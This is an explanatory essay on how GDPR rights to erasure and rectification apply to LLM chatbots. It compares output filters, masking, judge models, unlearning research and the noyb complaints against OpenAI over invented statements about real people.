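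The proposal would add an exception for developing and operating AI in Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5), which the Council of European Dentists reproduces (CED, 2026). The controller must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still finds such data in its datasets or in the model, it "shall remove such data". If removal requires disproportionate effort, it must instead, without undue delay, effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

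Suppose the property website's chatbot told a buyer that the surveyor has epilepsy. Once the provider learned of this, it would have to remove the information from the model or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the replies. The Commission's example of disproportionate effort, in a recital quoted by Out-Law News, is removing memorised data when that would require "re-engineering" the model. If re-engineering includes retraining, providers of large models could almost always keep the data out of replies instead of removing it from the model.

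Supporters see this as a way to make the law workable. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that anyone who collects vast amounts of data inevitably picks up sensitive information, so a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) stress that controllers would still generally have to keep sensitive data out, and that the exception covers only what remains despite their diligent efforts. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, favours keeping the approach but making it a duty throughout a system's life.

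EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that sensitive data could stay in AI systems whenever removing it is considered disproportionate. It also warns that a separate provision on legitimate interests could make the right to object ineffective. That would matter to the surveyor, whose case involves no sensitive data, because objection is one of his two likely grounds for erasure.

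The EU's data protection authorities have also criticised the package's provisions on abusive access requests. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they welcome a clearer definition of abuse but want it to depend on abusive intention. They do not think a request is abusive merely because the person has a purpose other than data protection. The surveyor might, for instance, ask for copies of the chatbot's replies about him so that he can sue for defamation.

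In December 2026 the proposal was still not law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the Council's October position as opening up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Article 9(5) could therefore change or disappear. The proposal is easy to confuse with an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) treats both as parts of one Commission package, but the AI Act amendment does not change the rights to erasure and rectification.

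If the clause became law, it could also affect ordinary personal data. A provider would argue that if filtering is enough for data about someone's epilepsy, it must be enough for an address. The surveyor could reply that the legislators allowed for disproportionate effort in Article 9 but chose not to in Article 17, and that Article 9(5) sets conditions for processing sensitive data without changing a person's right to have data erased. His reading follows the text more closely, but a court might be reluctant to accept it because the provider would have to do more to remove his address than Article 9(5) alone would require for his medical history.

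## Blocking a person's data in outputs without changing the model

In late November 2024, Reddit users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It either refused to reply or stopped with an error message. People on social media soon found other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that halts the model's output before the user gets it.

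OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block after about a week. It would not discuss the other names, but public information offers clues about some of them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to get his data deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, had not asked OpenAI for anything, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This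 Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Crude name matching had already harmed one real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. He had trouble with travel, payments and post until he died in 2023, because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

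The block was also a poor remedy for the people it may have been meant to help. Turley complained that ChatGPT had made false claims about him and then "effectively erased" him. The filter blocked accurate information about his work along with the invented scandal.

Developers using OpenAI's API could still get replies containing all these names. If the surveyor complains to the provider and the provider blocks his name in its own chatbot, the property website's chatbot may still give out his address. The website's operator should ask the provider whether its filters cover API customers, and be ready to build its own filter.

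### Name lists and namesakes

The simplest filter checks each reply against a list of terms, like Snap's for My AI, and shows a fixed message instead of any reply that contains one. This takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time. If the chatbot displays replies word by word, the software has to hold some text back until it has checked it. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models and a filter that checks their replies a sentence at a time, cutting them off at the first violation.

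The software has to check the question as well as the reply. If a buyer asks whether the surveyor lost his licence for fraud and the model replies "Yes", the reply contains no name to match. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) filtered the questions instead of the outputs in multiple-choice tests because the model's output was a single letter.

A list can't distinguish the surveyor from other people with his name. Suppose the chatbot produces 200 outputs containing that name, 20 about him and 180 about other people. The website could block all 200, or add a classifier, a program that estimates from the context whether an output is about him. Say the classifier catches 95% of the outputs about him and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

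| | Name block | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs about the surveyor that it stops | 20 | 19 |
| Outputs about the surveyor that it misses | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs about other people that it blocks | 180 | 9 |

The classifier looks much better, but about a third of the outputs it blocks are still about someone else. That share rises when the name is more common. If only 20 of 2,000 outputs concerned the surveyor, the same classifier would block 19 of them and 99 about other people. To judge a filter, the website therefore needs both its error rates and an estimate of how common the name is.

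The one missed output matters too. If the classifier's errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one of the 20 outputs. That risk might be tolerable for his job title, but not for his home address if a former client has been threatening him.

The website can avoid most of this for the address by blocking the street and house number instead of his name. Few replies about a namesake would contain them, and the chatbot could still recommend him as a surveyor. The fraud claim is harder to block because a model can word an accusation in many ways. A rule that blocks his name next to "fraud" or "struck off" will miss some of them, and it will also block replies that correctly deny the claim.

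### Masking personal data of every kind

Masking software replaces personal data in replies with placeholders. CNIL prefers this kind of general rule to a blacklist. The software finds phone numbers and email addresses mainly by their format, and uses a trained model to recognise names and addresses in running text. Several tools are free and open source, so the main cost is setup and testing.

The PLLuM system masks names, addresses, phone numbers and national ID numbers in both prompts and replies, using a detector based on Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft. Its developers' claim that this guarantees GDPR compliance for all later processing is far too strong, given how often such tools miss personal data. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested name removal on case files in a project that hides suspects' race from prosecutors. Presidio missed at least one name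 in 71.3% of the cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and OpenAI's GABRIEL, running on the language model GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. The study mainly aimed to validate its authors' own tool, which did better.

These figures count whole cases, so the tools would look better on a chatbot's short replies. If every file had 20 names and the errors were independent, a tool that missed just over 5% of names would miss at least one name in two thirds of the files. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports much better results for one filter, which blocked 828 of 847 personal details in the output of the model DeepSeek-R1, including all 100 names. It also caught all 50 phone numbers, but its scores imply that about half of the items it flagged as phone numbers were something else.

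The errors probably don't affect everyone equally. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card for Privacy Filter that the tool can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and can redact public organisations by mistake. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) finds that language models also fail on ambiguous names. May, Jordan and Brown, for example, are ordinary words or places as well as names. A surveyor with an unusual name could therefore get less protection than his colleagues, so the website should include his actual name and address in its tests.

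Masking only home addresses lets the chatbot still recommend surveyors by name, but it takes some judgement. A detector can recognise an address but can't tell whether anyone lives there, and a surveyor who works from home may want buyers to have the address. Masking doesn't help with the fraud claim.

### A second model that checks each reply

The website can ask another language model whether a reply contains information about a listed person, instead of matching text. Thaker and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. They took a copy of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, that was already fine-tuned on the whole set, and tried to keep 2, 10 or 20 of the authors out of its answers. To detect those authors, they compared GPT-4, the original Llama-2-7B, a small classifier trained on the TOFU data, and a plain search for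 the authors' names.

Each cell below shows the share of questions about the listed authors that the system refused, followed by the share of other questions that it answered correctly.

| Authors to block | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Trained classifier | Name search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% / 99.8% | 82.5% / 75.3% | 97% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 97.5% / 99.6% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 99% / 99% | 94% / 100% |
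| 20 | 92.2% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 97% / 93% | 92% / 100% |

With 10 names on its list, Llama-2-7B rejected almost everything, so a weak judge can make a chatbot useless. GPT-4 performed well, though having generated the TOFU data may have helped it. Current models should do better still. The name search did about as well as GPT-4, but mainly because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. In real conversations, people refer to someone as "he" or "the surveyor you mentioned", and many people share a name. The researchers assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to defeat the filter, so the figures are probably a best case.

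The judge requires a second model call for every reply, which adds delay and a fee. Unlike a list, it can use context, for instance to tell a surveyor in Ghent from a footballer with the same name. It can also recognise the fraud accusation in new wording. But it only blocks the claim, so the buyer does not learn that the claim was false.

### Instructions in the prompt

The website already sends the model instructions with each question, and could add an instruction not to give out the surveyor's address. This takes almost no work, but it relies on the model that memorised the address to follow the instruction.

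Thaker and colleagues got mixed results with this method. They instructed several models to answer 300 questions about Harry Potter as if they had never come across the books, and had GPT-4 score how much familiarity the answers showed. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score and worked better on larger models. On the TOFU benchmark, a one-line instruction did not change the model's answers. The Harry Potter instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%. Newer models follow instructions much better, but the website should still check that an added rule doesn't make its other answers worse.

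Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a more elaborate version of this idea in *In-Context Unlearning*. They fine-tuned models on tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. To counteract one training example, they put it at the start of the prompt with a wrong label, followed it with two to six other examples with correct labels, and then asked the model to label a new text. The wrong label was meant to lower the model's confidence about the example to what it would have been without training on it.

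They measured unlearning with a statistical test for distinguishing this result from that of a model that had never trained on the example. They set the test to raise false alarms 1% of the time, so with perfect unlearning its success rate would also be 1%. For 10 deletions on a set of reading comprehension questions, the test's success rate fell from 2.47% to 1.40%. The model's accuracy also fell, from 72.2% to 60.3%, compared with a drop from 72.0% to 68.7% for 5 deletions. Across the labelling tasks and the questions, the method usually left fewer traces than gradient ascent, which changes the weights by training in reverse on the unwanted data.

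This method suits the surveyor's case badly. The website would need the text the model trained on, and would have to send it to the provider with every question. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether someone could extract personal data from such prompts, and they leave open whether the method works for open-ended text. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that making a model give wrong answers is not true forgetting. Giving the model more false statements about the surveyor would also be a poor way to comply with a request about a false claim.

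### Supplying the correct fact

Filters can keep the fraud claim from buyers, but rectifying it requires correct information, which the website can supply through its retrieval index. The website would first check the professional body's public register, then write a short dated entry stating that the surveyor is a member in good standing. When a buyer asks about him, the software finds the entry and sends it to the model with the question.

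This needs a retrieval system, a reliable source and someone to keep the entry up to date. It adds a few dozen tokens per question. It can fail if the software doesn't find the entry, for example because the buyer misspelled the name, or if the model repeats the claim anyway. The website can reduce the second risk by adding a filter for the claim. The entry should state his membership and leave out the accusation, since a model that gets "he did not commit fraud" in its prompt may well mention fraud to a buyer who only wanted a survey.

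The same technique would be counterproductive for the address, because putting the address in the prompt wouldn't remove it, and a fake one might send buyers to a stranger's home.

### Routing questions away from the model

The methods so far check the model's answer or try to influence it. A website can also keep some questions from reaching the model. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for customers who receive only text from an API.

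One method starts with two copies of a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters. It leaves one copy unchanged and trains the other so that its predictions diverge from the first copy's on questions about the unwanted data but stay close to them on other questions. The software runs each user question through both copies and measures how far their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the unchanged small model answers. Otherwise, the question goes to the large model.

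In a test on TOFU with 20 authors to block, the system diverted 93% of the questions about those authors and 3% of the others. The overlap between the answers and the original text about the blocked authors fell from 91.9% to 38.2%, close to the 39.9% scored by a model retrained without those authors. Training took about three minutes on a single graphics card.

The design matters, since a simpler version of the method caught only 3.3% of the same questions. The number of examples matters too. Results were poor with 100 or 200 sample questions about the 20 authors and stabilised only at 300. The property website has one surveyor and a screenshot, so it would have to write the examples itself and retrain after each new request. It should also return a fixed message to diverted questions, because a small model may invent an address. Xie and colleagues say that their method reduces exposure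 of the data but does not erase them from the large model.

The table compares the methods for the surveyor's two complaints.

| Method | What the website needs | Main cost | Address | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | His name or exact address | Blocked namesakes, if it lists the name | Blocks it | Blocks some wordings |
| Masking | A detection tool | Missed and wrongly masked data | Blocks most home addresses | No help |
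| Second model | A list and a capable model | Another model call per reply | Blocks it in most cases | Blocks it, but does not correct it |
| Instruction | A line in the prompt | Unreliable, may affect other answers | May block it | May block it |
| Correct fact through retrieval | A verified, current entry | Upkeep | Unsuitable | Can correct it |
| Routing | Many sample questions and a graphics card | New training for each request | Blocks most questions about it | Blocks most questions about it |

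For this surveyor, a sensible combination would be a rule that removes home addresses, backed by an exact match on his own address, plus a retrieval entry on his professional status.

### Whether the provider's unlearning works better

Unlike the website, the provider can change the weights through machine unlearning. If this works, it protects the surveyor in every customer's chatbot. Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning by fine-tuning had not proved more robust than filters, and that neither had clearly met the legal requirements. Later research mostly supports their view.

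Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested 11 unlearning methods on TOFU. They checked whether each method removed the unwanted data, preserved the model's other knowledge, avoided revealing whose data it had removed, and left the provider with evidence of the removal. No method met all four criteria. Seven removed the data thoroughly, but only one of the 11 preserved the other knowledge, and its outputs revealed whose data were missing.

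To measure the evidence, they compare the model before and after unlearning. For a question $x$ and answer $y$, the gap is

$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left[ \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_u$ for the new ones, and $A$ for the positions of the answer's tokens. If unlearning cuts the probability of each token in the surveyor's address from 50% to 0.5%, the gap is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If the gap for other people's data stays near zero, the provider can show that it changed something specific to him. It would still not prove that the address is gone, because another prompt might bring it out.

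The proposed improvement is in effect an output filter with a very good detector. In its second stage, the original model drafts each answer, and the software discards drafts with too large a gap and tries again. Scores improve on average, but the provider still runs the weights that contain the data.

Removed facts can also return when a provider rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, which engineers call quantisation. Providers often do this to make the model cheaper to run. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the removed texts. After rounding to 4 bits per weight, this rose to about 54%. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery above 80% in some settings and explains that this happens because unlearning typically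 changes each weight very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the provider then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* reduces the problem by training for larger changes, but a customer usually can't check which unlearning method or rounding its provider uses.

Further training can have a similar effect. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the removed data, and those treated with several common methods quickly relearned it. The paper's own method resisted better but fell short of retraining. If the provider removes the surveyor's address this year and then trains the next version on a fresh copy of the same web page, the address could return.

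Unlearning methods require someone to have defined exactly which data to remove, as Staufer points out, and they don't establish what a model has memorised about a person. Thaker and colleagues also found that models unlearned by fine-tuning were more likely to invent an answer than to decline. If the provider unlearned the surveyor's address this way, the model might give buyers another person's address instead.

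A website that uses the model should keep its own output filter even if the model's provider reports that it has unlearned a person's data. The website can switch the filter on immediately and test it after every model update. The filter protects the person only on that website, though, so they still have reason to seek erasure from the provider.

### A list of people who asked to be forgotten

The website has to keep the surveyor's address in order to block it. After a few years, its block list might contain the names and addresses of several hundred people who wanted the website to erase their data, perhaps along with the accusations they most wanted to suppress. Someone who stole the list would get all of this in one file.

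The website can reasonably argue that it needs the entry to comply with the surveyor's request, and that a legal obligation is one of the exceptions to erasure in Article 17(3). CNIL suggests "rejection lists" for web scraping, so that developers can avoid collecting the data of people who object. The website should store only enough for the filter to work, keep it apart from its other records and use it for nothing else. It could store a hash, a string of characters computed from the address, instead of the address. A hash still counts as personal data for a firm that can test addresses against it, and it fails to match if the model writes "St" instead of "Street".

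Some filters also expose the names on the blocklist. Thaker and colleagues included the names of the authors to be blocked in their question to GPT-4, so a website that used this method with an outside provider would send that provider every complainant's name with every reply. An instruction such as "never mention this man's address" puts his name into the main model's prompt, and the name could then appear in an answer. Exact matching on the website's own server avoids both problems.

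Even if the list of blocked names is secure, the chatbot's behaviour can reveal who is on it. In the ChatGPT case, strangers compiled a list of blocked names within days and began speculating about lawsuits and deletion requests. Zittrain had made no request, but the block made it look as if he had. Unlearning has the same weakness. Tiwary and colleagues note that signs of a successful deletion suggest both that the model had the data and that the person asked for their removal. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which attackers even reconstructed the removed data by comparing the model before and after unlearning.

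The best way to avoid revealing who complained is to apply the same rule to everyone. If the chatbot gives the same reply whenever a user asks for any surveyor's home address, the user cannot tell from it which surveyors complained. This is another reason to prefer general rules, although they also block some information that nobody objected to.

### Whether suppression counts as erasure

Computer scientists increasingly say that blocking a person's data in a model's outputs does not erase it. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve that term for methods that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without particular data, and would call refusals and blocked outputs suppression. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also separates deleting a record from blocking an output, which may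 leave the data's influence recoverable. These are technical definitions, however, and because the GDPR does not define erasure, a court could give it a different meaning.

The best legal argument for suppression comes from a case about search engines. In *Google Spain*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in May 2014, a Spanish man objected that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about a forced sale of his property. The Court held that Google was a controller for its search results and could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper was entitled to keep the notices online. The title of Article 17 of the GDPR later included the phrase "right to be forgotten". Lawyers call the removal of such links delisting. The notices stay on the newspaper's site, and people can still find them with other search terms.

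The surveyor is harmed when buyers type his name and get his address. A filter prevents this, much as delisting by a search engine does. If EU law is satisfied when Google removes a page from the results for a person's name but leaves the page itself online, a chatbot operator can fairly question why it should have to do more.

Two differences weaken the comparison with *Google Spain*. In that case, the data remained in a newspaper, which had its own reasons to publish them and its own claim to freedom of expression. A chatbot's filter leaves a trace of the data in a commercial product, and no journalist or reader has an interest in keeping the surveyor's home address there. Delisting is also more reliable. Once Google removes a link from the results for a name, it stays out of those results, whereas a filter that works 95% of the time lets the address through about once in every 20 attempts.

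The GDPR's wording is another obstacle to treating an output filter as erasure. The law has a separate right to restriction, and Recital 67 lists making data "unavailable to users" as one way to restrict them, which describes an output filter fairly exactly. If hiding data were enough for erasure, it would be hard to explain why the law has both rights.

The comparison with search engines fits the website better than the provider. Like Google in the Spanish case, the website presents information that someone else holds, and it can't delete the original. Once it has removed the address from its replies and deleted its own copies, it has little left to erase. The provider holds the weights and decides when to retrain them, so it is more like the newspaper, but it lacks the newspaper's reasons for keeping the data. CNIL is willing to accept filters where retraining is disproportionate, which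 helps the provider, but CNIL bases this on the cost of retraining and doesn't claim that the data are gone.

Delisting is an even weaker precedent for rectification. Removing a search engine's link to a false story doesn't supply the correct facts. If the website merely blocks the fraud claim, a buyer who got it last month still believes it, and one who asks today gets no answer instead of learning that the surveyor has a clean record. Article 16 entitles the surveyor to accurate data, so for this complaint the website should add the correct entry as well as the filter.

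## The noyb complaints against OpenAI over false statements

The surveyor wants the property website to correct the false fraud claim and delete his address. Two people have already asked OpenAI for something similar, with help from noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded. One complained about a wrong date of birth, the other about a false story that he had murdered his children. Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026, but OpenAI's replies show how a provider may respond when a deployer asks for a correction.

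### A wrong date of birth in Austria

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian supervisory authority, the DSB, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly got his birthday wrong instead of replying that it didn't have the information. Meyer (2024) reports in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* that the man was Schrems himself. David Rosenthal tested GPT-4o on the same birthday and got four different October dates.

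Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him a copy of his data. OpenAI refused the first request because it had no way to correct the date. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. Noyb says OpenAI responded to the second request without disclosing anything about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients. According to CPO Magazine, OpenAI had also refused to correct an error-filled biography of Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher who complained in Poland in August 2023.

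noyb invoked the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), the right to rectification in Article 16 and the right of access in Article 15. It asked the DSB to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to order OpenAI to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

The complaint moved slowly, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In May 2024 the DSB tried to get the two sides to settle. In June OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. The DSB concluded in September that Austria was not solely responsible for the case, and on 20 January 2025 the Irish DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit. In late October 2026, almost two and a half years after filing, noyb's list of AI cases still listed it as pending.

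### An invented murder in Norway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply, which noyb (2025) reproduces in its complaint, described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also stated that he had been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder a third son, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

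The murders never happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. Some of this could be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the origin of the murder story is completely unclear.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb calls a "template-answer". In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. This complaint relies on the accuracy principle alone. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked Datatilsynet to limit the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

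For the main order, noyb cites Article 58(2)(d), which lets an authority tell a controller to bring its processing into compliance in a specified way. This suits the problem better than Article 16, because Holmen mostly needs protection from future replies. Fine-tuning is a more doubtful choice, because Jensen considers further training "often" ineffective for correcting information. OpenAI could fine-tune the model as ordered and still have one that sometimes produces the story.

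According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had since gained online search. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that the new version had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But it objects that the false data may still be in the model, and argues that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as much as data it shows to users.

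That objection assumes that the model stored the story. But chatbots can make things up on the spot, as heise online points out. If ChatGPT did so here, the weights may contain nothing about a murder to delete. noyb's stronger point is that ChatGPT feeds users' conversations back into training by default, so a made-up story that was not in the original model could end up in a later one.

OpenAI's fix is also of limited use to deployers. Web search is part of the ChatGPT product, so a firm using the same model through the API without a search tool could still have received the murder story.

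### Both cases end up in Ireland

Cross-border complaints about a company go to its lead authority, and noyb tried to keep both cases out of Ireland. In the Norwegian complaint, it argued that OpenAI's Dublin office, which opened on 13 September 2023, was probably a formality. noyb found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer support, and inferred that decisions about the model were still made in the United States. If no EU office makes those decisions, there is no lead authority, and Norway's authority can decide the complaint itself.

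The argument failed in practice, and the DPC had become lead authority by 30 June 2025. That is the date of the last entry in noyb's log of the Holmen case, which still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

A property website that operates in one country would probably avoid this delay, because its national authority could handle the surveyor's complaint without sending it to Ireland, even if the model's provider has its headquarters there. The first European decision on a chatbot's false statement about a person could therefore concern a small deployer.

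### Why a correction is harder than a deletion

For outputs, erasure only requires the chatbot to stop giving out certain data. The website can filter the surveyor's exact address and test whether it still appears. Correction is much more demanding because the chatbot has to give the right answer.

A filter that blocks "9 October 1987" next to Schrems's name would still let through 14 October, 3 October or any other wrong birthday. Blocking all dates of birth near his name would stop these errors, but it would also block the correct date if the model ever produced it. Blocking his name altogether, the option OpenAI described, would also hide everything true about him, as it did for Jonathan Turley.

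OpenAI probably overstated the difficulty of blocking false statements about a person without also blocking accurate ones. It agreed to filter out only the false statements about the Australian mayor Brian Hood. A second model that checks each reply can also distinguish a date of birth from a date in a lawsuit, although such checks make mistakes. But these methods only suppress errors, which falls short of the correction Schrems is entitled to under Article 16.

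Changing the model's answer to one question may not change its answers to others, as Nolte and colleagues' Macron edit showed. A provider that trains its model to answer "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" correctly would also have to test it on questions about crimes in Trondheim, about fathers convicted of murder, and about Holmen in other languages.

### The accuracy principle and the taskforce report

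Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires every reasonable step to be taken to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Under the full text, which Digitalakademie BW (2024) reproduces in German in its training slides, inaccuracy is assessed with regard to the purposes of the processing. noyb omits this qualification, the part of the article most useful to OpenAI, when paraphrasing it in the Holmen complaint.

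Whether a record is accurate can depend on its purpose. If a client accuses the surveyor of fraud, his professional body can accurately record that the client made the accusation, even if it is false. The same sentence would be inaccurate on a list of surveyors whom the body has struck off. A provider can try to argue similarly that its model exists to generate plausible text, and that the text serves this purpose whether or not it is true.

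The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which brought together the national supervisory authorities, considered this in a report of 23 May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains that the report gives only the authorities' preliminary views. The taskforce distinguishes the model's input data from its output data. It accepts that training is not necessarily meant to provide accurate facts, and that a probabilistic system may produce made-up outputs.

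But the taskforce did not accept this as an excuse. Users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, including those about individuals, "regardless of their actual accuracy", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to explain that the text may be biased or made up. This helps people avoid misreading the outputs, but it is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to the report, as quoted in iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* (2024).

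The taskforce did not say what would be sufficient. No current model is right about everyone, so a duty to produce only true statements would make general chatbots unlawful. The words "every reasonable step" allow a less extreme reading, that a controller must reduce errors in general and act promptly on those it knows about. The surveyor has told the website about the fraud claim, so the website has to act even on this reading.

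### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI warns in its terms that, "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning", outputs may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. It also tells ChatGPT users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

This describes the technology fairly. The law firm Scheja und Partner (2024) calls a language model's output a "best possible guess". A user who understands this has less reason to believe an unsupported accusation. By contrast, Pesch (2025) argues from much the same facts that false statements about people violate the accuracy principle, and that the risk is greater because nobody can reliably prevent or even detect fabrications.

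noyb's lawyers argue that a company can't spread false information and then add a small notice that everything may be untrue. This seems right, for a practical reason. A general warning appears under true and false replies alike, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The reader also has little incentive to check. A home buyer who gets the fraud claim can simply hire another surveyor. If 200 buyers get the claim and 90% of them check the professional body's register, 20 still believe it, and the surveyor has no way to reach them.

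German courts have also held operators responsible for their systems' output, though under other laws. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on X that taxpayers funded the campaign association Campact. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* classes the case as an infringement of personality rights. xAI must now ensure that Grok does not repeat the claim, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. In May 2026 a Munich court barred a search engine's operator from repeating, in an AI overview, false claims that a company lured customers into subscription traps and ignored their letters. Each violation can cost the operator up to €250,000, according to the order published by LG München I (2026).

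These cases don't settle the noyb complaints. The claimants were organisations, which the GDPR doesn't protect, and the statements were publicly accessible, whereas ChatGPT showed the murder story to Holmen in a private conversation. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) lists public access as a condition of liability in its summary of the Grok case. But the GDPR has no such condition, and the German orders make it harder to argue that a chatbot's output can never count as its operator's statement.

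### Whether an invented statement is personal data

The complaint assumes that the murder story is personal data. If it isn't, Holmen has no right under the GDPR to have it corrected, and the accuracy principle doesn't apply to it. The lawyer Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, who works on AI and privacy at Volkswagen, question this assumption. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), they argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

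They define a hallucination as new, incorrect information that the system generates, as opposed to an error it reproduces from its training data. They consider the ability to make things up inherent to the models and part of their value to users, since a model needs it to write a novel, for example.

The GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't require the information to be true, which supports treating a model's made-up statements about people as personal data. The right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would make no sense if inaccurate data were not personal data. Excluding made-up statements would also have the odd result that OpenAI had to correct a birthday that was one day off in its training data, but not a murder that its model had made up.

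There is also a case for limiting the duty to correct. If a user asks for a comic story in which the surveyor is a dragon, the result contains his name but gives the reader no information about him. A duty to correct the story would be absurd. Meyerdierks and Jansen's distinction works well for such stories, and it puts Holmen's case on the other side because he asked a factual question and got what looked like a biography. The table applies the distinction to invented examples.

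| User's request | Output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is this surveyor?" | His professional body struck him off for fraud | Appears factual, so personal data |
| "Write a story in which he is a dragon" | He guards a hoard of floor plans | Appears fictional, so not personal data |
| "Write a crime novel about him" | He defrauds a client in his real home town | Fictional to the user, perhaps not to others |
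| "Can I trust him?" | Some clients may have concerns about fraud | Vague, but appears factual |

The crime novel shows a weakness of the distinction, because the user knows that the story is fiction, but someone who gets a screenshot of one paragraph may not. If appearance matters, the likely readers' impression seems the best one to use, and the taskforce expects them to believe what a chatbot outputs about individuals. Otherwise a provider could escape the GDPR by putting a notice under every reply that all of it might be fiction.

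A second condition is that the person must be identifiable. Holmen's full name, home town and family made him identifiable. A false story about a "Thomas Müller" with no further details might not identify anyone, because it could fit thousands of people. The surveyor's name, profession and town are probably enough to identify him.

This question is separate from the dispute over weights, since even Hamburg's Commissioner says people have rights over outputs. The website could therefore accept that the model stores nothing about a fraud and still accept that the fraud claim is personal data once it appears in a reply.

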